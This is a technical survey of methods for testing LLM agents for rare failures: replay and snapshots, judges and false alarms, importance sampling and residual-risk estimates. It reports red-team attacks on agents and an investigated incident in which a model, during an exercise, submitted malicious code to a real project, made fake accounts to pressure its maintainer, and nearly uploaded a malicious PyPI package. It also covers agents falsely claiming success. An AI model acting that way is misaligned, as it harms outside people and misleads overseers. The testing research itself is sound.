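Even a small chance of divergence at each step compounds over a long replay. If each step has a 99% chance of repeating exactly, only 67% of replays reach the same state after 40 steps. At 95% per step, only 13% do. Suppose the agent fails half the time from that state and 1% of the time from any other. The node's average measured failure rate would then be 34% with 99% repeatability and 7% with 95%, instead of 50%, and the search might run too few tests on the most dangerous branch it had found.

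The tester can compare the state a run reaches with the original state and, if the run has drifted, count it under a different node. Alternatively, the tester can define each node only by what the tester controls, such as the responses sent to the agent. The node's average then estimates how often those responses lead to failure across everything the agent may do in between. This average is meaningful, but it needs more runs and is little guide to any particular state.

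Snapshots avoid drift, but all the branches from one snapshot share the same history. Anthropic notes that repeated draws from the same point are highly correlated, so drawing more of them would have added little precision to its results. A hundred branches from one state at step 40 can accurately show what tends to happen from that state, but not what happens in runs that reach step 40 by another route.

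### Starting tests next to a failure

A tester who can return to an earlier state doesn't have to start every test from the beginning. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) used this ability in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* to test programs that had learned to play Super Mario Bros.

The search first runs on the game without the program under test, trying one action after another until it reaches the goal. Whenever Mario dies, it backtracks to an earlier state and tries a different action. Because the same action can have different results, the search repeats each one, and the detection formula for random testing gives the number of repetitions. If a result occurs one time in ten, the search must repeat every action in every state 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing it.

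The search ends with one successful path and a list of the points on it where a wrong move led to certain death, which Tappler and colleagues call boundary states. To test a program, they replay the recorded actions up to a boundary state, let the program take over, and check whether Mario dies within a set number of steps. They repeat each test and report how often the program fails. They also start tests a few steps before or after the boundary, or try every combination of the last few actions before it.

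They avoid starting in states from which death is unavoidable, because even a perfect player would fail there.

For the customer-record agent, a boundary state would be the moment after three of the four fatal responses. A random test reaches it in one run out of 125, but a tester who starts there needs five runs on average to find the failure. However, its history is part of a language model's input. If the recorded actions came from a script or a different model, the agent would be continuing a conversation it might never have produced, and it might behave differently.

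### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during a hacking exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was not part of the exercise, but the model described them as a simulated character.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. In long runs, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. The investigators edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate branches from the same point,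 they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions on average, the model said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). A single replay would probably have shown no attack, and the instruction would have appeared to work every time.

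The investigators had to ask the question in separate branches because asking it during the run itself might have changed what the model did next. However, they chose the additions at random and averaged the results, so the experiment measures the effect of more evidence rather than of any one fact. The model also resumed from a summary, whereas an instruction about what is allowed would normally come from the user or the harness.

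Anthropic came closer to changing one thing at a time in its own investigation of an incident in which Mythos 5 had been about to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. More realistic technical details raised the share of branches in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of branches either way. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload plan every time, although in 22% of branches the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

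The position of a change also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of branches when it was the last thing the model read, 55% when one turn followed it, and 40% when three did. A tester who adds the reminder only right before the dangerous step would therefore overestimate how well it works earlier in a run. In all these branches, the model had already read its own earlier steps towards the attack, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the bad behaviour may be a continuation of them.

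### Rollback in Petri

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has built-in rollback. An auditor model plays the user, invents the tool results and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model being tested. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that a rollback returns the tested model to an earlier point in the conversation with no trace of the abandoned branch, while the auditor keeps everything it saw there. Because the tools are simulated, there are no files to restore.

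In one of Petri's scenarios, a user at the start of a manic episode wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the model urges caution, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip.

It is unclear whether rollback finds more failures than separate conversations would. *Petri Concepts* does not compare the two, and the experiment in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested ways to make the scenarios more realistic, not rollback. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed rollback, but mainly to avoid choosing which branch to score. It also rewrote instructions that relied on retries and excluded scenarios that needed several branches, so any difference in results could not be attributed to rollback alone.

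Rollback could help an auditor by sparing it from repeating the opening turns and by letting it learn from earlier refusals. A fair comparison would have to give the versions with and without rollback the same budget and separate these two benefits. An auditor that started each conversation afresh but could read its previous attempts would have only the second benefit. Counting the audits that contain a failure would not be enough, because an audit with rollback can contain several attempts.

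## Whether a reported failure is real

Each of these searches produces a list of runs that the judge flagged, and some of the flags will be wrong. Fuzzers for ordinary programs have less trouble with false reports because a crash is easy to recognise. An agent that has done harm usually ends its run normally, often with a message that the job is done. The same action can also be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted. In the customer-record example, the correct and incorrect deletions use the same tool and differ only in the record number.

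*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer-service agents on the tau2-bench benchmark. In 1,730 of them, the final state of the environment did not match what the task required. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent's last message still claimed success. The share was just under half for airline and retail tasks but 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

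### Three kinds of judge

A judge can check the final state, the tool calls or the whole trajectory. A script that checks the final state usually gives the best evidence that harm occurred, because the agent's own account of its work can't affect the result. But the script can miss a leaked password, which leaves no trace in a database, or an agent that reaches the right result in a forbidden way. Advani reports that Cao and colleagues found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes on an earlier version of the benchmark broke a required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check.

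Checking the tool calls can catch many of these cases. For example, it can show that the agent read a secret file and then sent an email containing the secret. However, a tool call is only an attempt, and the server may have rejected it.

A language model can judge the whole trajectory and apply criteria that are hard to script, such as whether a message would mislead a customer, but it is also easier to fool. Advani used several prompts to test whether five models could tell false claims of success from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They relied too much on confident wording and were more likely to mark an agent as failed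 if it admitted it could not do the task than if it falsely claimed to have done it.

A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged a tenth of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge model caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. The judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

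Model judges also do better when they only have to compare an answer with a known correct one. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini was given the correct answers and agreed with human reviewers on 48 of 50 results. The reviewers had marked 43 of the 50 wrong, so a judge that rejected every result would have agreed with them on those 43.

### Nine real failures in 109 reports

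Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are real failures, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It flags 9 real failures and about 100 harmless runs, so only about 8% of its reports are real.

More generally, let *p* be the share of runs that are real failures, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Then

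$$\text{share of reports that are real}=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

The judge in this example gives the right verdict on 99% of runs, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a report is real. For half of the reports to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless runs. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 3,300 harmless runs with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the judge's false-alarm rate was this low.

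Counting every report as a failure would put the failure rate at 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate. The tester can subtract the expected false alarms, but the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs but the tester assumes 0.9%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the tester assumes 1.1%, it would be below zero.

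A person could still read all 109 reports and find the nine real failures. The Go-Explore study's estimate that 70% to 90% of findings were false alarms is therefore unsurprising, and it does not make the findings useless.

### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

Random testing produces false alarms at the judge's usual false-positive rate. A search guided by the judge's score produces them more often, because a false alarm earns the same reward as a real failure.

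Suppose the first 1,000 runs are random and contain one real failure, which the judge catches, and ten false alarms. The search then divides another 9,000 runs equally among variants of these eleven inputs. In variants of the false alarms, the judge makes the same mistake 90% of the time, for the same reason. The real failure recurs in only 10% of its variants because the agent is unpredictable. The search ends with about 7,400 false alarms and 83 real failures, so the share of reports that are real falls from 9% to 1%.

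*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in attacks that try to make a language model answer harmful requests. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. One attack, called best-of-N, makes small random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

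Other attacks in the study improved a request step by step, one using a judge's scores. Neither human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently as these attacks progressed. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that false alarms accumulate over many attempts than that a search learns to produce them. It also tested single answers rather than agents.

U-Fuzz avoids this by ignoring the judge's verdict during the search, but other searches need some way to check their reports afterwards.

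### Second judges and reruns

One check is to give every report to a second judge that played no part in the search. If this judge had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about eight real failures and one false alarm among the 109 reports. If it instead repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, it would confirm eight real failures and 50 false alarms.

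*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives some idea of how much different models' mistakes overlap. It compared five ways of judging agents that operate a phone, first with GPT-5-mini as the judge and then with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and counted the runs that at least four of the five methods got wrong. With GPT, they judged 30 successes as failures and 18 failures as successes. With Qwen, they got only 5 of the same 30 successes wrong, so a Qwen judge would have removed most of these false alarms. But they also missed 17 of the 18 failures and another 54 that were not in the GPT count. Requiring both judges to report a failure would therefore have thrown out many real ones.

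Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and still contradicted the human labels.

A tester can also rerun the agent with the same inputs to see whether the behaviour repeats. If it does not, the original report may still be correct, because a failure that occurs in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five reruns. A repeated failure report may also be wrong, since a judge that mistakes one kind of harmless run for a failure may make the same mistake on every rerun. The tester therefore has to check what happened in the environment.

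### Evidence from the environment

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) presents VERA, a testing system that bases its verdicts on such evidence. Each of its 1,600 test cases consists of a harmful outcome, a starting state and a script that checks whether the outcome occurred. The script uses the final state of the environment where possible, and the agent's tool calls where the final state is not enough to tell. It relies on the agent's words only when the words themselves are the harm, such as when the agent reveals a password.

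A language model plays the attacker and has up to ten turns to bring about the harm. The agent works with real programs for email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search in an isolated environment. If the attacker reports success, the script checks the claim. Otherwise, VERA skips the script and records no harm. The check guards against false reports of success, but VERA can miss harm that the attacker did not notice.

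Feng and colleagues tested attacks on four agent products, including Claude Code and Codex. On average, the attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker could only write to the agent as a user, and in 93.9% when the attacker could also alter tool results. Like VeriGrey's scores, these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

A language model also wrote the checking scripts, and Feng and colleagues don't report having people check how often the scripts are wrong. A script always gives the same result on the same evidence, but that result may be wrong every time. On harmless versions of the tasks, where the scripts check whether the agent finished the job, the success rate was only 70.5%. Agent errors, faults in the test environment and faulty scripts could each explain some of the recorded failures. A tester could look for false alarms by running each harm-detection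 script on the harmless version of the same task, where it should never find harm.

VERA's verdicts can also be used to test model judges. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, was 67% accurate on VERA's runs. Further training on data from VERA raised this to 93%, but the retrained model was only 61.7% accurate on a separate benchmark. Testers may need to recheck a judge that does well on one set of tests before using it on another.

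### What an injected fault can show

Even a real failure may not show what the tester thinks it does. Testers often give an agent a false tool result and count how often the agent acts on it. They may conclude that the agent ignored contrary evidence when it never saw any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) examined how often such tests support that conclusion.

The study used airline and retail tasks with four kinds of fault and 30 cases of each. In one kind, the tool falsely reports that it has updated a reservation, and the agent can discover this by opening the reservation again. In every case, the agent had to have a legitimate way to see the contradicting evidence before using the false information. The study tested an agent on a case only if that agent had solved the same task without the fault. Five agent configurations produced 1,191 runs with faults.

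The main analysis covered 141 runs with a false reservation update, and the agent relied on the false report in 101 of them:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the false report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

All 101 runs are real failures, but in only 17 did the agent rely on the report despite seeing evidence against it. In the other 84, the agent did not check in time, which needs a different fix. One model relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs without ever seeing the unchanged reservation, so its 100% failure rate does not show how it would have treated that evidence.

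He, Dong and colleagues also tested automated judges against human verdicts on 120 runs with faults. Three people reviewed each run independently, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The table shows how often three of the automated methods wrongly reported that an agent had relied on false information:

| Method | Fault present, agent did not rely on it | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a description of the fault | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 |
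| AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures | 16 of 30 | 8 of 39 |
| Rules learned from normal database states | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 |

The methods seem to have detected the fault rather than how the agent responded to it. A search over tool responses produces runs with injected faults, so a tester who measured false alarms only on ordinary runs would badly underestimate them for such a search.

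### Unrealistic tools and impossible tasks

A simulated tool can cause a failure by behaving in a way no real tool would. In the customer-record example, a language model simulating the database might report that a customer has no orders and list an unpaid order in the same reply. If the agent then deletes the wrong record, the developer may fix a problem that would never occur in real use.

The rules in SSCBench help prevent this. An injected fault must keep the tool's normal format and valid identifiers, and it may change only the fact under test. The tester also has to know which facts contradict each other. For example, an order's price need not match the current catalogue price.

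Feng and colleagues reduced the risk by using real programs, although in some tests the attacker could still replace an entire tool result. Neither study measured how often failures found with artificial results recur with real ones. A tester can check whether an individual failure recurs by recreating the situation in an isolated copy of the real system.

Some tasks are impossible for any agent. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which uses a separate planner to identify such tasks. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, and the planner searches for any sequence of actions that completes each task safely. AIProbe attributes an agent's failure to the agent if the planner finds such a sequence, and to the environment if none exists.

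In one test, the agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. It failed about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks, all of them impossible, so it had made no mistakes. Versions of the agent with deliberate defects failed about 2,140 of the 3,185 possible tasks. In a game for three cooperating agents, about 48 tasks were impossible, and the agents failed about 98 of the possible ones.

The planner cannot always give an answer. In Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, and running out of time does not show that a task is impossible. The planner also needs a simulator in which the same actions always have the same result.

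Mehta and colleagues did not test language-model agents, which have far more possible actions. To check whether such an agent's task is possible, a tester could ask a person or another agent to attempt it in the same environment. A success would show that the task is possible, but a failure would not show that it is impossible. Even if the task is impossible, the agent is excused only for not finishing it, not for other mistakes it makes along the way. For example, if nothing in the database distinguished the two customer records, the agent could still have asked the user before deleting one.

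### Unsafe patterns that tests leave out

Even a reliable judge will miss failures that the tests never trigger. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) presents SafeAudit, which looks for such gaps in tests of agents' tool calls. A language model lists plausible sequences of tool calls and where each could go wrong, then turns them into specific user requests.

In one example, a user asks the agent to forward confidential financial results to the "billing head". The contact search returns both an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent picks one without asking. In other patterns, the agent uses a value it read earlier that has since changed, takes the wrong field from the right record, or does not check whether an action worked.

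Chen and colleagues turned an existing benchmark's cases into 7 to 20 safety rules for each environment to find out which patterns the benchmark already covered. They added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removed each new case once the agent handled it safely. They counted the cases that were still unsafe at the end as gaps in the benchmark.

The evaluation covered three benchmarks and 12 environments, with 500 new cases for each environment. For GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, between 12.8% and 78.0% of the new cases remained unsafe. For GPT-5, tested in five environments, the range was 6.6% to 13.4%. Because the cases were written to cause trouble, these percentages don't show how often the agents would fail in ordinary use.

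The results also depend on a model judge with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. A case counted only if the judge labeled it unsafe in every round. This removes many chance mistakes but not consistent ones, which could account for a good part of the GPT-5 figures. When Chen and colleagues repeated four of the GPT-4o-mini tests with a second judge, the figures changed by up to 11 percentage points. In all four tests, SafeAudit still found more gaps than a simpler method that asked a language model directly for unsafe cases.

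Testers can build these patterns into a search by making a tool return two plausible matches or by changing a record after the agent has read it.

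## What the results say about risk in use

A confirmed failure proves that the agent can fail in a certain way, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Developers usually also want to know how likely that path to failure is, and how often the agent will fail in use by any path. Guided search is good at proving that a failure is possible, and it can sometimes show how likely one path is. It rarely shows the overall failure rate because it favors some paths over others.

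In the customer-record example, tree search with a good score took 16.5 runs on average to find the wrong deletion. This doesn't mean that the agent would fail in 6% of runs in use. If the tester knows that each of the four faults has a 3.2% chance in use, multiplying the four chances gives the probability of that path, about one in a million. But other combinations of faults might also make the agent fail. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure, and the probability of that path is only a lower limit on the overall failure rate. If it is one in a million and 5,000 other paths have a probability of one in two million each, the agent fails about once in 400 runs. If the search finds nothing, the rate is still unknown, because searches of this kind generally cannot prove that failures are absent, as Lee and colleagues note.

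### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate the overall rate without waiting for failures to turn up at their natural frequency. The tester draws dangerous runs more often than they would occur in use and then counts each one for less. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of run *x* in use and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The weight of the run is *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), and the estimated failure rate from *n* runs is

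$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

where *F* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A run that the test draws 1,000 times too often counts for one thousandth, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 runs in use, the test raises this to once in 10, and every failure has a weight of 0.001. In 1,000 test runs, the tester sees about 100 failures. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives about 0.0001, the true rate. The number of failures will typically differ from 100 by 9 or 10, so the estimate has a relative error of about 10%. Plain random sampling would need about 1.1 million runs to get the same relative error.

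A tester can do the same with the customer record by giving all five forms of each response equal chances. The fatal combination then comes up once in 625 runs instead of once in a million, so each failure has a weight of about 0.00066. After 10,000 runs the tester should have about 16 failures and an estimate that is typically within 25% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need 15 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

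These cases are easy because every failure has the same weight. Suppose the first agent has another fault that also causes one failure in 10,000 runs in use, but the test draws that failure only once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the tester will report half the true failure rate, still with an apparent error of 10%. If the test did draw it, that one run would have a weight of 100 and push the estimated failure rate above 10%, about 500 times the true rate.

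*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, limits such weights by mixing some ordinary runs into the test. If a tenth of the runs come from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the wild overestimate, but a test of 1,000 runs would still miss the neglected fault 99% of the time.

### Finding a failure takes less than measuring the rate

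*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration on trained agents. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. The test varied only the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the position of the body for the humanoid.

The finished humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 runs, so its runs provided little information to guide a search for dangerous starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on data from earlier in the agents' training, when they failed much more often. To find a failure, they drew a batch of starting conditions and ran the one that the predictor rated most dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, they drew all kinds of starting conditions but favoured the dangerous ones, then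 weighted the results to correct for this.

The best distribution for estimating the rate favours them less than one might expect. If one start leads to failure 100 times as often as another, the test should boost its frequency only ten times as much, because the rate depends on the square root of the failure probability. The table compares the number of runs needed. For the rate, the target was an estimate within a factor of three of the truth, 95% of the time:

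| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

(The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, so the savings do not exactly match the other columns.)

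The predictor reduces testing much less when estimating the failure rate than when searching for a failure, because a search needs only one bad start, while an estimate has to sample every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some dangerous starts, the estimated rate will often be too low. They suggest also running random tests and using their estimate if they find at least several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

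Their method also assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. That held for a humanoid learning to stand, but a language-model agent may stop making its early mistakes and start making new ones once it can plan further ahead.

### Why ordinary searches have no valid weights

To weight a failure, the tester needs to know how likely the fuzzer was to try the input that caused it and how likely that input is in real use. A fuzzing run usually provides neither probability. The chance that VeriGrey would try a given hostile message on run 60 depends on the first 59 runs, and the fuzzer does not calculate it. Nobody knows how likely a real attacker is to write that message either.

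Ordinary MCTS always follows the branch with the highest priority, so every other branch has a probability of zero at that step, and the formula would divide by zero when weighting a failure there. A rollout can fairly represent what happens from its starting point onwards if its random choices follow realistic probabilities. But the search did not use those probabilities to choose the starting point, so the average at the root of the tree is not a failure rate.

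A search could supply valid weights if it made its choices at random, recorded the probability of each, and never gave a possible failure a probability of zero. It could instead split the weight whenever it branches. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) did this for text that a model is still writing.

Suppose the method starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, it groups them by how likely they seem to end badly. If 5 look dangerous and 95 do not, it draws 50 copies from the dangerous group and gives each a weight of 0.001, which keeps the group's total weight at 0.05. It also draws 50 copies from the other group, each with a weight of 0.019. Every copy then continues independently, and the process repeats. At the end, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that failed.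 This estimate is right on average, even if the method sorts the responses badly.

Bad sorting makes the estimate less precise. In a test with a small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories for one prompt was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version, which sorted stories by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score, was as precise as plain sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. Sorting by the toxicity score throughout was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many, so plain sampling would have been better. Even with the best version, a single estimate from 14,336 samples was typically off by more than the true rate. That rate is itself a rough estimate, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

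Because the method always samples from the original model, a tester can reuse the results of an expensive test after changing the definition of failure, for example to correct a faulty judge. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures over six times as common. Two methods that had concentrated on the original failures underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the versions that used internal activity stayed within about 2% of it.

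The experiments covered single responses. With an agent, each copy would be an unfinished run, and the tester would need snapshots to duplicate it.

### Weights over a long run

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed with agents in mind, for estimating the rate of failures as rare as one in a billion. The method changes a copy of the model so that it fails more often, samples from the copy, and weights each output by how likely the original model was to write it.

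The weight is a product over all the tokens, so small differences between the two models can compound in long outputs. If the models differ by 1% in the probability of each token, always in the same direction, the difference grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Similar failures can then have very different weights, and one of them may determine most of the estimate. The copy may also learn to fail in only a few easy ways. The method therefore penalises changes that move the copy too far from the original, and raises the penalty when a few weights start to dominate.

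For one set of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training the copy. But each event was simply a particular token appearing in the output, and the models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare was still a factor of about 16. That may be enough to tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar agents.

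### What BOA's score measures

BOA, the program that searches an agent's possible outputs, is a partial exception because it tracks how likely the model was to write each one. It can report the probability of every unsafe trajectory it finds, assuming that the tools always respond in the same way.

The overall safety score is harder to interpret. Its definition weights each trajectory by its probability, but Lin and colleagues describe it in their experiments as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. These can be very different numbers. If BOA explores one safe trajectory with a probability of 0.9 and nine unsafe ones with a probability of 0.001 each, the score is 0.99 by the definition and 0.1 by the count.

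If the search covered everything above BOA's likelihood threshold, the probability-weighted score would measure how often the agent behaves safely when it stays within that set. The count also depends on where BOA searched, so it supports only a rough comparison between models searched in the same way. Lin and colleagues also count a tool call as safe if it is too malformed to run, which raises the scores of models that often make such calls. They point out that Llama-3.1 8B benefited most from this rule and still came last.

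With enough computation, BOA could check every trajectory that meets the threshold. If all of them were safe and the judge made no mistakes, the tester would know that any unsafe trajectory has a probability below the threshold. The overall failure rate could still be high, because a million unsafe trajectories, each with a probability of one in 100 million, add up to 1%. In the earlier example with a likely and an unlikely token at each step, about 93% of ten-token outputs met the threshold, so a clean result would limit the failure rate to about 7%. For 100 tokens, only 12% met it, so a clean result would leave 88% of the model's ordinary outputs unchecked.

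### Estimating what the tests have not seen

A tester may also want to know how much a long test has left undiscovered. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from those they have seen only once. For a fuzzer, a species can be a path through the code. If *f*<sub>1</sub> paths have occurred exactly once in *n* runs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run follows a new path is

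$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one run at random from the records. The chance that it found a path no other run found is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

Böhme ran AFL on a program that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. If every new bug shows up as a new path, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is no higher than the chance that it takes a new path.

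That condition can easily fail for an agent. The customer-record agent makes the same tool calls whether it deletes the right record or the wrong one. After 625 random runs without a failure, each sequence of tool names would probably have occurred many times, so the Good-Turing estimate would be zero. But the real chance of a failure in the next random run is 1 in 625. The 3/*n* rule avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on what a failure looks like.

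The formula also assumes that every run comes from the same distribution, but a guided fuzzer changes its inputs as it learns and may get better at finding a particular bug. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that this makes the usual estimates of residual risk much too low. A tester who trusts them may stop the fuzzer orders of magnitude too early.

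The estimated chance of further discoveries can also be too high if the tester counts each new piece of code as a separate species, because one unusual run can pass through a thousand of them. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example with 1,021 pieces of code seen only once after 100 runs. The formula gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, and since there are three, the estimate is 3%. In their tests on real programs, the median error fell to a fifth. The same correction is needed when the species are pairs of consecutive tool calls, since a single strange run may contain dozens of new pairs.

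All these estimates apply to the next test, not to a customer's use of the agent. Böhme notes that they hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

### The rising cost of each discovery

Böhme and Falk (*Fuzzing*, 2020) studied how many more bugs a tester finds with more machines. They used data from nearly 300 programs and simulated faster machines by compressing the timing of recorded tests. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines again, perhaps by two.

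This is because testing finds the common bugs first. Suppose a program has one bug that appears in 1 of every 100 runs, another in 1 of every 1,000, another in 1 of every 10,000, and so on. Doing ten times as many runs in the same time will find each known bug ten times as fast but reveal only about one more bug.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google increases its fuzzing machines a hundredfold, from 25,000 to 2.5 million, then finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find up to five more. This is reassuring if attackers search the same way, but an attacker with a better method may find the next bug with far fewer machines.

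Their figures don't apply directly to agents, because a test of 100 agent runs is so short that doubling it may still reveal several common failures. But the general warning still applies. A month without new failures may only mean that finding the next one will take ten times as many runs, and that failure could still delete a database.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Jones and colleagues use a small test to predict failures over many more queries, by looking at how the highest probabilities of a bad output grow with the number of queries.

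The method assumes that if the worst of *n* queries produces a bad output with probability *p*, then −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose *p* is one in a million at *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 at *n* = 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Continuing the pattern gives 6.1 at *n* = 10,000 and 4.1 at *n* = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce a bad output about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test had a probability above one in 10,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

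They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but answering such questions is very different from acting as an agent.

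The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries received in real use. Starting from a fuzzer's best inputs would break this assumption. Jones and colleagues also warn that optimised searches can find cases too rare to come up in practice.

Testing an agent would also take a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, they could get the probability of one specific answer directly from the model. To estimate the probability of useful instructions in general, they had to sample at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million outputs. A million agent runs of 426,000 tokens each would take 426 billion tokens.

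### Tests that resemble real use

The most direct way to estimate how often an agent will fail is to sample the work that users give it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this before a model's release, including for coding agents. It starts from real traffic and has a second language model simulate the tool responses. At first, a judge mistook simulated runs for real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. When the simulating model had extra help, such as a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

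Realistic runs do not make rare failures easier to see, but real traffic could supply the *P*(*x*) that importance sampling needs, at least for the kinds of tasks people already give to agents.

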